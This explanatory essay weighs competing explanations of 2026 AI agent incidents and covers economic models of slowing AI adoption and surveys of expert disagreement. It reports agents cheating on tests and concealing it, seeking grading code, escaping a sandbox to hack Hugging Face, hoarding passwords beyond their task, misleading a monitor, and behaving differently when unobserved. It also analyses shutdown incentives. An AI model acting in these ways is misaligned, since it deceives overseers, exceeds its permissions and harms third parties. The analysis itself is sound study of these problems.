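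### Acemoglu's argument, step by step

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an essay first published in September, Acemoglu (2026) offers an explanation of the incidents that he considers simpler than models becoming too advanced. He starts with the scores companies use in reinforcement learning. Companies cannot put "be useful and honest" into a formula, so they score what they can count, such as users' approval, time spent with the product, completed tasks and benchmark results.

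A model can raise each of these scores without doing what the company hoped for. If users prefer answers that praise them, training for approval produces flattery. Training can also produce overconfidence. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so training on the test rewards confident guesses.

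Acemoglu's list also includes cheating and concealment, and both are common. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The next step in Acemoglu's argument is more speculative. Companies want one model to write code, do legal work and solve hard mathematical problems. They keep adjusting the whole model rather than building a separate one for each task, or an application that uses only some of a general model's abilities. Acemoglu suspects that each round of adjustment makes the model overfit, meaning that it fits the new measure so closely that it gets worse at other things. He admits that nobody can be sure, because the models are so complex and opaque.

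Acemoglu uses "distorted intelligence" to describe models that are strong but unreliable because companies trained them on narrow measures. In *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), Agenda Magasin's Norwegian translation of his essay, he writes that most people who read about Hugging Face imagine a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He imagines a car that has an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes, and he would keep it off the road until it is safe.

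Acemoglu proposes that companies use simpler measures that are harder to game, and that they confine models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, so that a fault in one field does not spread. But a customer-service agent can game even a measure as simple as the number of closed complaints. The second proposal also has a problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a narrow assignment in one field, and they left it because the answer seemed to lie outside. Acemoglu could reply that they were using a general model with many more abilities than the test required, but a model built only for hacking tests would still have known how to hack.

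### Aligned with whom?

In his argument about concentrated power, Acemoglu asks whose goals AI should serve. Here he uses the same question to separate two problems that people tend to combine under the word "alignment" but that he thinks need different remedies. One is whether AI serves society as a whole or only the people who own it. The other, which he calls "more urgent", is preventing a superintelligent AI from going rogue.

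The Hugging Face incident shows why the distinction is useful. The agents' behaviour served neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, which makes the case easy to classify. A model that flatters its users is harder to classify because it may be failing them while doing exactly what its maker's business requires. Better technical control would not help if the maker did not want to change that behaviour.

Gans agrees that the question matters. He points out that somebody always chooses what a machine-learning system is trained to achieve, so the model reflects that person's judgement. He recalls the writer Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic had drawn up a constitution for its AI without anything like a public convention. But he thinks Acemoglu's account of rogue agents is about a different problem, that people cannot fully specify what they want.

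### Does narrow training spoil the rest of the model?

Good evidence supports Acemoglu's claim that training on imperfect measures leads models to cheat. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident and found that agents searched increasingly often for hidden files and grading code as training went on, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. In the earlier experiment, o3 also became more inclined to please its grader as training continued.

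His claim that training on one task distorts a model's behaviour on others also has some support. Schneier on Security's *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models only to write insecure code. When given prompts unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

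However, the insecure-code experiment gives less support to the overfitting explanation. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The task was equally narrow in both versions, so narrowness alone cannot have caused the misbehaviour. It seems to have mattered whether the model was learning to harm an unsuspecting user or to help one who had asked for insecure code.

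Anthropic's investigation also fits the theory poorly. Its researchers found biased reasoning in some training records, but such reasoning did not become more common as training progressed, and adding training environments designed to improve alignment reduced it. If every extra layer of training tended to distort the model, adding those environments should have made the problem worse, unless distortion depends on the quality of the training rather than the amount.

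### Tegmark's society of agents and Brooks's box

In his October interview, Tegmark used the agents' cooperation, quarrels and suspicions to illustrate his claim that AI is becoming a new species. InternetUA reports that he regarded their behaviour as complex social interaction.

OpenAI's account supports that description. Agents divided the work among themselves, offered their expertise in return for help, and complained when others got in their way. One proposed emailing the owner of a data set to ask for access, asked the group to approve or veto the idea, and was told not to do it. Some agents stopped their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might help the group. This resembles the third premise of Tegmark's argument, that a capable system has reason to gain resources whatever its goal.

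But social behaviour is weak evidence of a new species. OpenAI had trained some of its agents to delegate work and communicate, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation began as an extension of that training. The group was also easy to mislead, as the agent that obeyed "GO" showed. Hundreds of agents combined their efforts and achieved more than any of them could have alone. That should worry people, and it would be just as dangerous if the agents had no meaningful social life.

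Brooks had described the practical problem in his January 2026 scorecard, before any of this became public. He wrote that companies cannot simply release LLMs as they come out of training, and added, "More training doesn’t make things better necessarily. Boxing things in does" (reproduced in New Savanna, 2026).

The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured strongly supports Brooks, since the same model behaved far better in a better box. However, OpenAI had already put the July agents in a box, and they escaped. Adding a restriction to an LLM that gives customers false information does not make it better at escaping, but an agent that is good at finding security holes may also find them in the box. Anthropic had a related problem when it later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated, so it raised no alarm.

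### Both superintelligent and distorted

Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans's main objection is that this is a false choice. He answered that such systems are "super AND distorted", and that this combination is the traditional concern of AI safety. He compared Acemoglu's diagnosis to Bostrom's story about a paper clip machine that is dangerous because it is extremely capable and pursues a badly chosen goal.

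None of the agents of July 2026 was superintelligent, but Gans needs to show only that ability and distortion can grow together. The July agents' behavior suggests that they can. The agents discovered previously unknown security flaws and used them to earn points that the test did not offer.

Acemoglu's definition of intelligence makes the two readings sound more opposed than they are. He wrote that goal-driven behaviour is not enough for intelligence, since plants and insects have it, and that real intelligence is general-purpose, holistic and typically well adapted to its environment. By that standard, a machine that pursues a foolish goal is not very intelligent, however well it achieves it. People can use the word this way, but doing so does not make them safer, because a machine that was unintelligent in this sense could still defeat every security team in the world to improve a test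 score.

As a description of what went wrong, distorted intelligence is a kind of misalignment, because the agents pursued something other than what their makers wanted. Acemoglu names a likely cause. Wiener's bottle factory, which maximised production until its owner went bankrupt, had the same fault. Safety researchers have studied reward hacking for at least a decade, and OpenAI's report lists it first among the causes.

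The substantive disagreement is about what happens next. Acemoglu suspects that the models are "a brittle house of cards", more likely to malfunction and collapse as people demand more from them. People who fear misalignment in the traditional sense expect a stronger model to pursue the wrong goal more competently. A brittle model is dangerous mainly to people who rely on it, and they can protect themselves by relying on it less. Relying on it less would not protect them from a competent model with the wrong goal. Hugging Face, for example, had never used the agents that broke into its systems.

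Acemoglu also wrote that he has seen no convincing sign that people would lose control of the models if companies trained and monitored them better. The July incident does not refute this, because although the agents escaped OpenAI's control for a time, the company's best monitoring was not running. Tegmark could agree with Acemoglu here, but he doubts that anyone will manage to train and monitor a superintelligence well enough.

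### What would tell the readings apart

None of the three men has published forecasts in quite this form, but their explanations imply different things about stronger models.

| | Tegmark: loss of control | Acemoglu: distorted intelligence | Brooks: badly boxed LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If companies keep training as they do now | Models pursue wrong goals more competently and may hide it | Models malfunction more often, including on unrelated tasks | Models stay unreliable |
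| If companies improve measures and monitoring | Visible cheating falls, but the danger can remain | The problem largely goes away | Results depend mostly on the restrictions around the model |
| If companies confine a model to one field | It helps until the model is able to get out | It helps a great deal | It helps a great deal |
| Evidence against the reading | Strong agents with open-ended goals seek no extra power, even when they expect nobody to notice | Well-trained models still deceive people or seize resources | Strong models break out of well-built restrictions again and again |

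So far, stronger models do not seem to cheat more. In early December the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test that ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Cheating included freeing up disk space by deleting a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 percent and reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

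It is better to compare models from one company, because comparisons between companies mix up how capable the models are with how carefully they were trained. In a simulation based on its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 percent of the time. These figures count against the idea that models become more likely to malfunction simply by becoming stronger. They fit Acemoglu's belief that better training would help, although 30 percent is still alarming.

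A falling rate would also fit Tegmark's reading if the newer models had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's evidence doesn't rule this out. Its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows what they would do if they thought it was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. It is hard to assess a model by questioning it if its answers depend on who it expects to read them.

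Researchers could test Acemoglu's theory more directly by training two copies of one model. They would train the first only on legal work, and the second on legal work followed by coding, mathematics and customer service, with a separate narrow score for each kind of work. If Acemoglu is right, the second copy should cheat and flatter more on tasks that neither copy has practised, and the gap should widen with each added score. If the gap appeared only when the training rewarded dishonest work, as the insecure-code experiment suggests, companies could keep their general models and correct the scores.

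Tegmark's reading requires different evidence, showing what the agents were ultimately pursuing. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. The agents that stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords for the group come closest to what Tegmark fears. But the group formed to pass a test, so a badly designed score can still explain what they did. It could not easily explain an agent that had finished its task, expected no further reward, and still tried to keep the access it had gained.

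## An economic case for slow adoption without superintelligence

Acemoglu argued for slowing the spread of AI three years before the Hugging Face break-in, for reasons that would hold even if nobody built a superintelligence. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), he and Todd Lensman, then a doctoral student at MIT, asked when an invention might spread too fast, although economists usually worry that inventions spread too slowly. Acemoglu later rejected the idea that a society should always adopt technology as fast as possible, saying "I don't think there's any rule like that in economics" in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024).

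Their mathematical model describes a new technology that any sector of the economy can use and that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may be harmful, in which case the damage grows with its capabilities and with the number of sectors using it. Some of those sectors will be unable to go back to the old one. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of ChatGPT even after learning that it harms their pupils. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is harmful, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely to be.

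### A payroll firm and a newspaper

A simplified two-period example shows how these assumptions work. Suppose AI would earn a payroll firm and a newspaper $1 million each per period. There is a 25 percent chance that AI is harmful, in which case it does $2 million of damage per period at the payroll firm and $3 million at the newspaper. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether AI is harmful, even if nobody has used it. A business that adopts AI cannot go back, because it will have dismissed the people who used to do the work.

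If the newspaper adopts AI at once, society has a 75 percent chance of gaining $1 million and a 25 percent chance of losing $2 million in each period. That averages $0.25 million per period, or $0.5 million over two periods. If the newspaper waits, society gains nothing in the first period but has a 75 percent chance of gaining $1 million in the second, which averages $0.75 million. Waiting is therefore better, even though AI would probably do more good than harm.

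| Case | Adopt now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll firm | $1.0m | $0.75m | Adopt now |
| Newspaper | $0.5m | $0.75m | Wait |
| Newspaper, if it can go back | $1.0m | $0.75m | Adopt now |
| Newspaper, counting only $1m of the damage | $1.5m | $0.75m | Adopt now |
| Payroll firm, if AI's earnings and damage both triple in the second period | $2.0m | $2.25m | Wait |
| Payroll firm, if only the earnings triple | $3.0m | $2.5m | Adopt now |

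The payroll firm should adopt AI first because it risks less damage. The newspaper should wait, but only because it cannot undo adoption. An owner who bears $1 million of the newspaper's $3 million damage will still adopt immediately and leave the public to bear the rest. Private firms in the model adopt too fast because they don't bear all of the damage.

### The model in symbols

Acemoglu and Lensman's own model runs continuously through time and has many sectors, which differ in how much damage the technology could do there.

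| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Q₀, Q₁ | A sector's output with the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g₀, g₁ | Yearly growth of each | 2%, and either 2.6% or 3.8% |
| μ | Chance that the new technology is harmful | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is harmful | 5%, or after 20 years on average |
| η | Chance that a sector using it cannot go back | 50% |
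| δ | Damage as a multiple of the sector's output | 1 to 5 |
| ρ | Rate at which society discounts the future | 4% |

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

Q₁ − Q₀ > μλη × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)Q₁/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλ is the current risk of disaster and η is the chance of being stuck afterwards. The bracket is the cost of being stuck, which is all the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

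As years pass without a disaster, μ falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Meanwhile, the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Society can therefore accept it in sectors with higher and higher δ. Adoption should begin slowly and then accelerate because the expected damage depends on μ multiplied by δ. A fall in μ from 20 to 19 percent makes little difference to which sectors should adopt, while a fall from 2 to 1 percent roughly doubles the damage society can risk.

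With 2.6 percent growth, the formula implies that no sector should adopt for about 18 years. Adoption should reach 29 percent of sectors after 30 years, 78 percent after 40, and all of them soon afterwards.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users would take a risk for almost no gain. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent chance of harm by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. With a 5 percent chance instead, full adoption takes about 24 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the right numbers.

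### Why faster growth can call for more patience

Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology may justify adopting it more slowly. Waiting a year costs society that year's extra output, however fast the technology will grow later. But the damage in a sector that cannot reverse adoption grows along with the technology. A loss that starts at $1 a year has a total present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent and $500, seven times as much, if it grows at 3.8 percent.

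Faster growth also makes the technology useful sooner, and this effect matters more in the early years. At 3.8 percent growth, the first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18, but full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of just over 40.

The result holds only if the damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. If damage stays fixed while output grows, faster growth calls for faster adoption, as it does for the payroll firm when only AI's earnings triple. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show that faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Their assumption that damage grows with capabilities fits disinformation, which becomes more persuasive as models improve, much better than it fits harms that better models reduce, such as factual errors in a payroll program.

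### A ban for risky sectors or a tax for everyone

A government could keep firms from adopting the technology too quickly by taxing its use in each sector at a rate equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. Setting these rates requires detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate is simpler, but it can delay adoption without changing which firms adopt first.

In the two-period example, the newspaper's owner gains $0.75 million by adopting now instead of waiting, while the payroll firm gains only $0.25 million if it bears all the damage it causes. So a tax on early use that is high enough to stop the newspaper will also stop the payroll firm, which should adopt now. A temporary ban on AI in newspapers would stop only the newspaper. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media as a real case in which sectors could adopt AI in the wrong order, since AI disinformation might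 be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

They therefore favour letting low-risk sectors decide freely whether to adopt the technology, while barring it from high-risk sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox and find that combining it with a tax generally works better than either policy alone. They compare it to the European Union's proposed AI Act, which placed stricter rules on high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

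Officials still have to know which sectors are risky. The people best placed to tell them often work for the developers, and *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that developers who disagree with a regulator about how far to go have little incentive to report honestly. But sorting sectors this way requires less information than setting a separate tax for each one, because officials need only a rough ranking and a date.

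### If people discover harm only by using AI

The newspaper's argument for waiting depends on being able to learn whether AI is harmful without using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and thinks it unrealistic for many harms. Laboratories can test a drug before doctors prescribe it, but they have more trouble predicting how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. For instance, an AI tutor might demoralise pupils by making it easy to cheat in exams, but also give them better lessons over the years.

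Suppose there are many newspapers, and the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of them that use AI. If all of them wait, they learn nothing and face the same risk in the second period. Under this assumption, the best plan is for 75 percent of them to adopt immediately, whereas all of them should wait if they would find out about any harm just by waiting. Slower adoption slows learning, which is a drawback of caution that Acemoglu and Lensman left out.

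If the newspapers can also give up AI after adopting it, trying it may be worthwhile even when they expect it to do more harm than good at first. With a 40 percent chance of harm, each newspaper that adopts AI would cost society $0.2 million on average in the first period. But if every newspaper tries it, they will all know by the second period whether it is harmful, and there is a 60 percent chance that each can then safely earn $1 million.

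The table compares Gans's results with how fast a society that could learn nothing should adopt AI. An optimist here is someone who, before seeing any new evidence, expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms.

| How people learn about harm | If users can go back | If users cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; moderate pessimists should speed up |
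| From time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists should slow down; pessimists should not change |

Gans's case for speed is weaker if small trials work well. In his model, using AI at 1 percent of newspapers gives only a 1 percent chance of detecting harm. A careful experiment could do much better by comparing those newspapers with the rest. Gans himself recommended small experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). Acemoglu and Lensman named experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work. All three have less to disagree about when a trial would settle the question. The hardest cases are harms such as mass disinformation, which may appear only when a technology is widely used and therefore hard to withdraw.

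In October 2026, Gans applied the same reasoning to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI models to clearly defined fields. He called it "basically anti-experimentation" and said that if the industry had taken this approach from the start, people would probably not know about AI at all. That goes too far, since thousands of lawyers could still use a model confined to legal work, and everybody would learn something from their mistakes. But nobody would discover uses outside the fields that the people setting the limits had imagined, and ChatGPT's users have found many such uses.

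In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that, in many of the situations he models, making developers liable for damage works better than restricting them in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that governments can rely on charging firms after a disaster. By then, the firms that can stop using the technology will have done so, and the others cannot stop even if charged. A charge would deter firms only if they expected beforehand to pay it.

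Gans's argument about learning excludes catastrophes from AGI, which he considers a different technology. He also leaves out the concentration of power, because it is unclear whether any amount of testing would help governments deal with it.

### Slowing use without stopping development

A person can accept Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slowing AI and still think, like Brooks, that AGI is far away. They need only believe that AI might do serious damage, that some uses will be hard to reverse, and that people will learn more by waiting. The harms Acemoglu mentioned to MIT were damage to the job market, misinformation and the manipulation of consumers. Their model excludes runaway growth, because its equations work only if the technology grows at a lower rate than society discounts the future.

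The argument therefore gives little support to a ban on developing superintelligence, even though Acemoglu has endorsed one. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. Society gives up some output by delaying adoption but gets a better technology later. If development stopped too, society would also lose those improvements. In practice, adoption and development are harder to separate, because AI companies fund research partly with revenue from customers.

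Limits on use would also miss dangers that arise before a product has any users. In the model, a sector that does not use the technology suffers no damage, but Hugging Face did suffer damage. A company could use AI to build a more powerful successor without selling either. People who fear loss of control therefore have reason to regulate development, while those who fear disinformation or damage to schools can concentrate on use.

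*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in development, which removes the danger of moving to a stronger system but not the danger of the systems that already exist. An extra month of pause is worthwhile if what researchers learn in that time reduces the risk of later development by more than the risk existing systems pose during the month. A laboratory may also have more computing power when it resumes, so it could advance faster than before.

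In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose that a regulator cap how far a company can expand the use of its technology or advance its development in each period, and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. Their model allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or lose less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, this cap gives society the best guaranteed result even if the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. They leave where to set the cap and how to enforce it to democratic debate.

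Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 pause letter "premature" in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That version of their paper is dated 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. Under their rule, a regulator would have to take that news into account when setting the next limit.

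## Faculty between the camps, and studies of why experts disagree

Acemoglu's case for slowing AI does not depend on superintelligence, so someone can support some of Tegmark's policies without sharing his fears. Several other MIT professors accept only part of one side's argument. Dylan Hadfield-Menell works on misalignment, Kevin Esvelt fears what people could do with machines that obey them, Daniela Rus treats robots as tools, and Aleksander Mądry has criticised hype about both AI's promise and its dangers.

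### Four professors who fit neither side

Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at CSAIL. He wants AI systems to follow the goals and values of their users "and of society as a whole". This covers both Tegmark's worry about control and Acemoglu's question about whose goals a machine serves. Like Tegmark, he signed the 2023 extinction statement. But he describes his group's goal as making AI safe to deploy, which only makes sense if researchers can make progress on the problem.

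His best-known work challenges the idea that a capable machine will resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and three colleagues at Berkeley described a machine whose goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, but which is unsure what they are. Suppose the machine is considering a plan that will either earn or cost its owner $10. It can act at once, or wait and let her switch it off if she dislikes the plan.

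| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | How often the owner judges correctly | Average gain from acting at once | Average gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 99% | Always | $9.80 | $9.90 |
| 99% | Four times in five | $9.80 | $7.90 |

An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good does better by leaving its off switch alone, because its owner will stop the plan only if it is bad. Once the agent is nearly certain that the plan is good and knows that its owner makes mistakes, it does better by ignoring her. So a machine won't necessarily resist shutdown, but its willingness to accept it depends on caring about the owner's wishes and doubting its own judgement. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee either in a superintelligence. A model that cares only about pleasing its grader would have no such reason to leave the switch alone.

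Esvelt is a biologist at the MIT Media Lab who also signed the extinction statement. In *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023), he and four colleagues described a class exercise in which MIT students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. However, making a pathogen is much harder than identifying one. The exercise also had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it did not show how much the chatbots added.

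This danger does not require a machine with goals of its own. A model that obeyed everyone would be especially dangerous, because it would obey a terrorist. Brooks's doubts about robot hands offer little reassurance, because the terrorist could do the physical work. Some of the remedies Esvelt and his colleagues proposed, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen every order, do not involve controlling AI.

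Rus, a roboticist who became director of CSAIL in 2012, is closer to Brooks. In *The Heart and the Chip* (2024), she and the writer Gregory Mone present robots as tools that extend what people can do. But she also takes seriously the complaint that nobody understands how large neural networks reach their decisions. In 2020 she and colleagues, mostly in Austria, trained a network with just 19 control neurons to keep a car in its lane, which made it far easier to see what each neuron was doing. She later co-founded Liquid AI, which grew out of this research, so she has a commercial interest in it. Lane-keeping is also much simpler than writing software, and the method may not make large networks understandable.

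Mądry, a computer scientist, told GBH in June 2023 that the hype about AI swung between optimism and existential risk, and left out how to regulate AI and fit it into daily life. He worried about misinformation, spam, blackmail and phishing messages aimed at particular people. That October, OpenAI put him in charge of a new team to assess catastrophic risks from its models, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. This is consistent with his criticism of the hype, because someone can dislike how people talk about a danger and still think a company should measure it. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning.

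### MIT names on the open letters

Signatures reveal some agreements that the public quarrel hides.

| Document | What it calls for | MIT signers include |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training stronger models | Tegmark, Isola |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Tegmark, Isola, Hadfield-Menell, Esvelt, Maes, Aral, Ju Li, Eric Alm |
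| Red lines call, September 2025 | An international agreement on limits by the end of 2026 | Tegmark, Acemoglu, George Church (also at Harvard) |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Acemoglu, Wilczek |

Hardin lists both Wilczek and Acemoglu as signatories. Wilczek's signature is unsurprising because he co-wrote the 2014 warning with Tegmark and Hawking. Acemoglu's is more informative because he dismissed talk of extinction in 2023, then two years later endorsed a demand from Tegmark's institute that was stronger than the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Neither man is among the names the Center displays with that statement.

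The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* begins its list of concerns with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with extinction, so a person can sign because of the first and disbelieve the last. Acemoglu expressed a similar economic concern in July 2026, when he signed a separate economists' statement that urged policymakers to steer AI towards complementing people. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), he described the focus on AGI as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

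The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* similarly brought Acemoglu and Tegmark together. It warns of mass unemployment and disinformation as well as machines that people can no longer control, and it leaves the red lines for diplomats and scientists to define. Its examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance. Someone could support these bans without believing that a machine will ever have goals of its own. Both men are also listed as supporters of an earlier call, AI 2030, from the youth-led campaign group Encode.

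Acemoglu and Tegmark therefore agree on more policies than one would expect from their arguments, though they might stop agreeing if companies showed that a superintelligence would reliably obey its owners.

The lists are a poor guide to what MIT's faculty as a whole thinks. The eight professors on the extinction statement are less than 1 percent of a faculty of more than 1,000, and the list doesn't show how many of the others disagreed, had no opinion or never saw it. Who signed also depended partly on who was invited. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers before it published the pause letter, according to Struckman and Kupiec. One early signer told them that he or she "didn't read it all". Only a survey of a random sample of the faculty could show how common each view is.

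The signature totals are unreliable. Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in spring 2023, but the letter's page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), later showed 31,810. For the superintelligence statement, the institute has displayed 71,390 signatures on one website and 134,015 on another.

### Do sceptics know the argument?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have never studied the case for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of 111 people who had published research on AI, worked with machine learning or studied it at graduate level. About two-thirds were academics. Respondents rated how well they knew certain concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

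Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Brooks and Rus fit the first description fairly well, and Tegmark fits the second.

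But many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. That position is reasonable and resembles Mądry's in 2023.

Field found that 63 percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Tegmark's claim that a capable system has reason to resist being stopped. (The summary of the study gives a more dramatic figure, that only 21 percent had heard of the idea. According to the detailed results, 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well.)

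People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The correlation was even weaker for knowing about the alignment problem in general, at −0.10. The gap was larger on whether we could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

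Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. But worry could just as plausibly lead people to read about the dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and they were unusually worried and unusually familiar with the terms. A few such people can produce much of a correlation in a sample this size.

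Sceptics could also make the same argument in reverse. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a tool for modelling how neighbouring things such as pixels depend on one another, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. That correlation was 0.28, slightly stronger than the one between knowing about instrumental convergence and being concerned about risk. It would be just as hasty to conclude from this that worried people need to learn more statistics.

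The survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI changes how concerned people are. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment, a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different texts had similar effects. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test of whether education changes minds, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would be persuaded if someone explained the argument to them.

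Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and he gathered the answers before the proofs and hacking incidents of 2026.

### Forecasters who heard each other out

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a longer discussion, which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute organised among 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts on AI or its risks, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers could change their minds, but again neither group moved much towards the other.

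One of the best cruxes the researchers found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about 1 percentage point.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. For many of these sceptics, then, as for Brooks, the main question was how soon AI would become dangerous and how much time people would have to respond.

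Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within months or a few years, which is weak evidence that they can predict a century ahead. The experts knew more about AI, but the researchers had chosen them because they were concerned about its risks. The study had only 22 participants, selected for their disagreement, so it cannot show how common either view is.

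### What 272 specialists feared

A larger MIT study used a much lower threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon. In this Delphi study, the specialists answered separately, saw how the group had answered, and then reconsidered, over three rounds in late 2025.

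MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the specialists judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if AI development continued without further intervention. With reasonable and affordable precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent. Their list of the most severe dangers included AI with dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competition between developers, concentrated power and false information. The list combined the main concerns of Tegmark, Esvelt and Acemoglu.

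These figures estimate the risk of catastrophe, which the study defined as an event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm. That is a lower bar than existential risk. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a severe cyberattack could meet the definition without threatening humanity's future. The separate figures also can't be combined into an overall probability, because the risks overlap. A single cyberattack might count under several headings, and the researchers warned against adding the figures up. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

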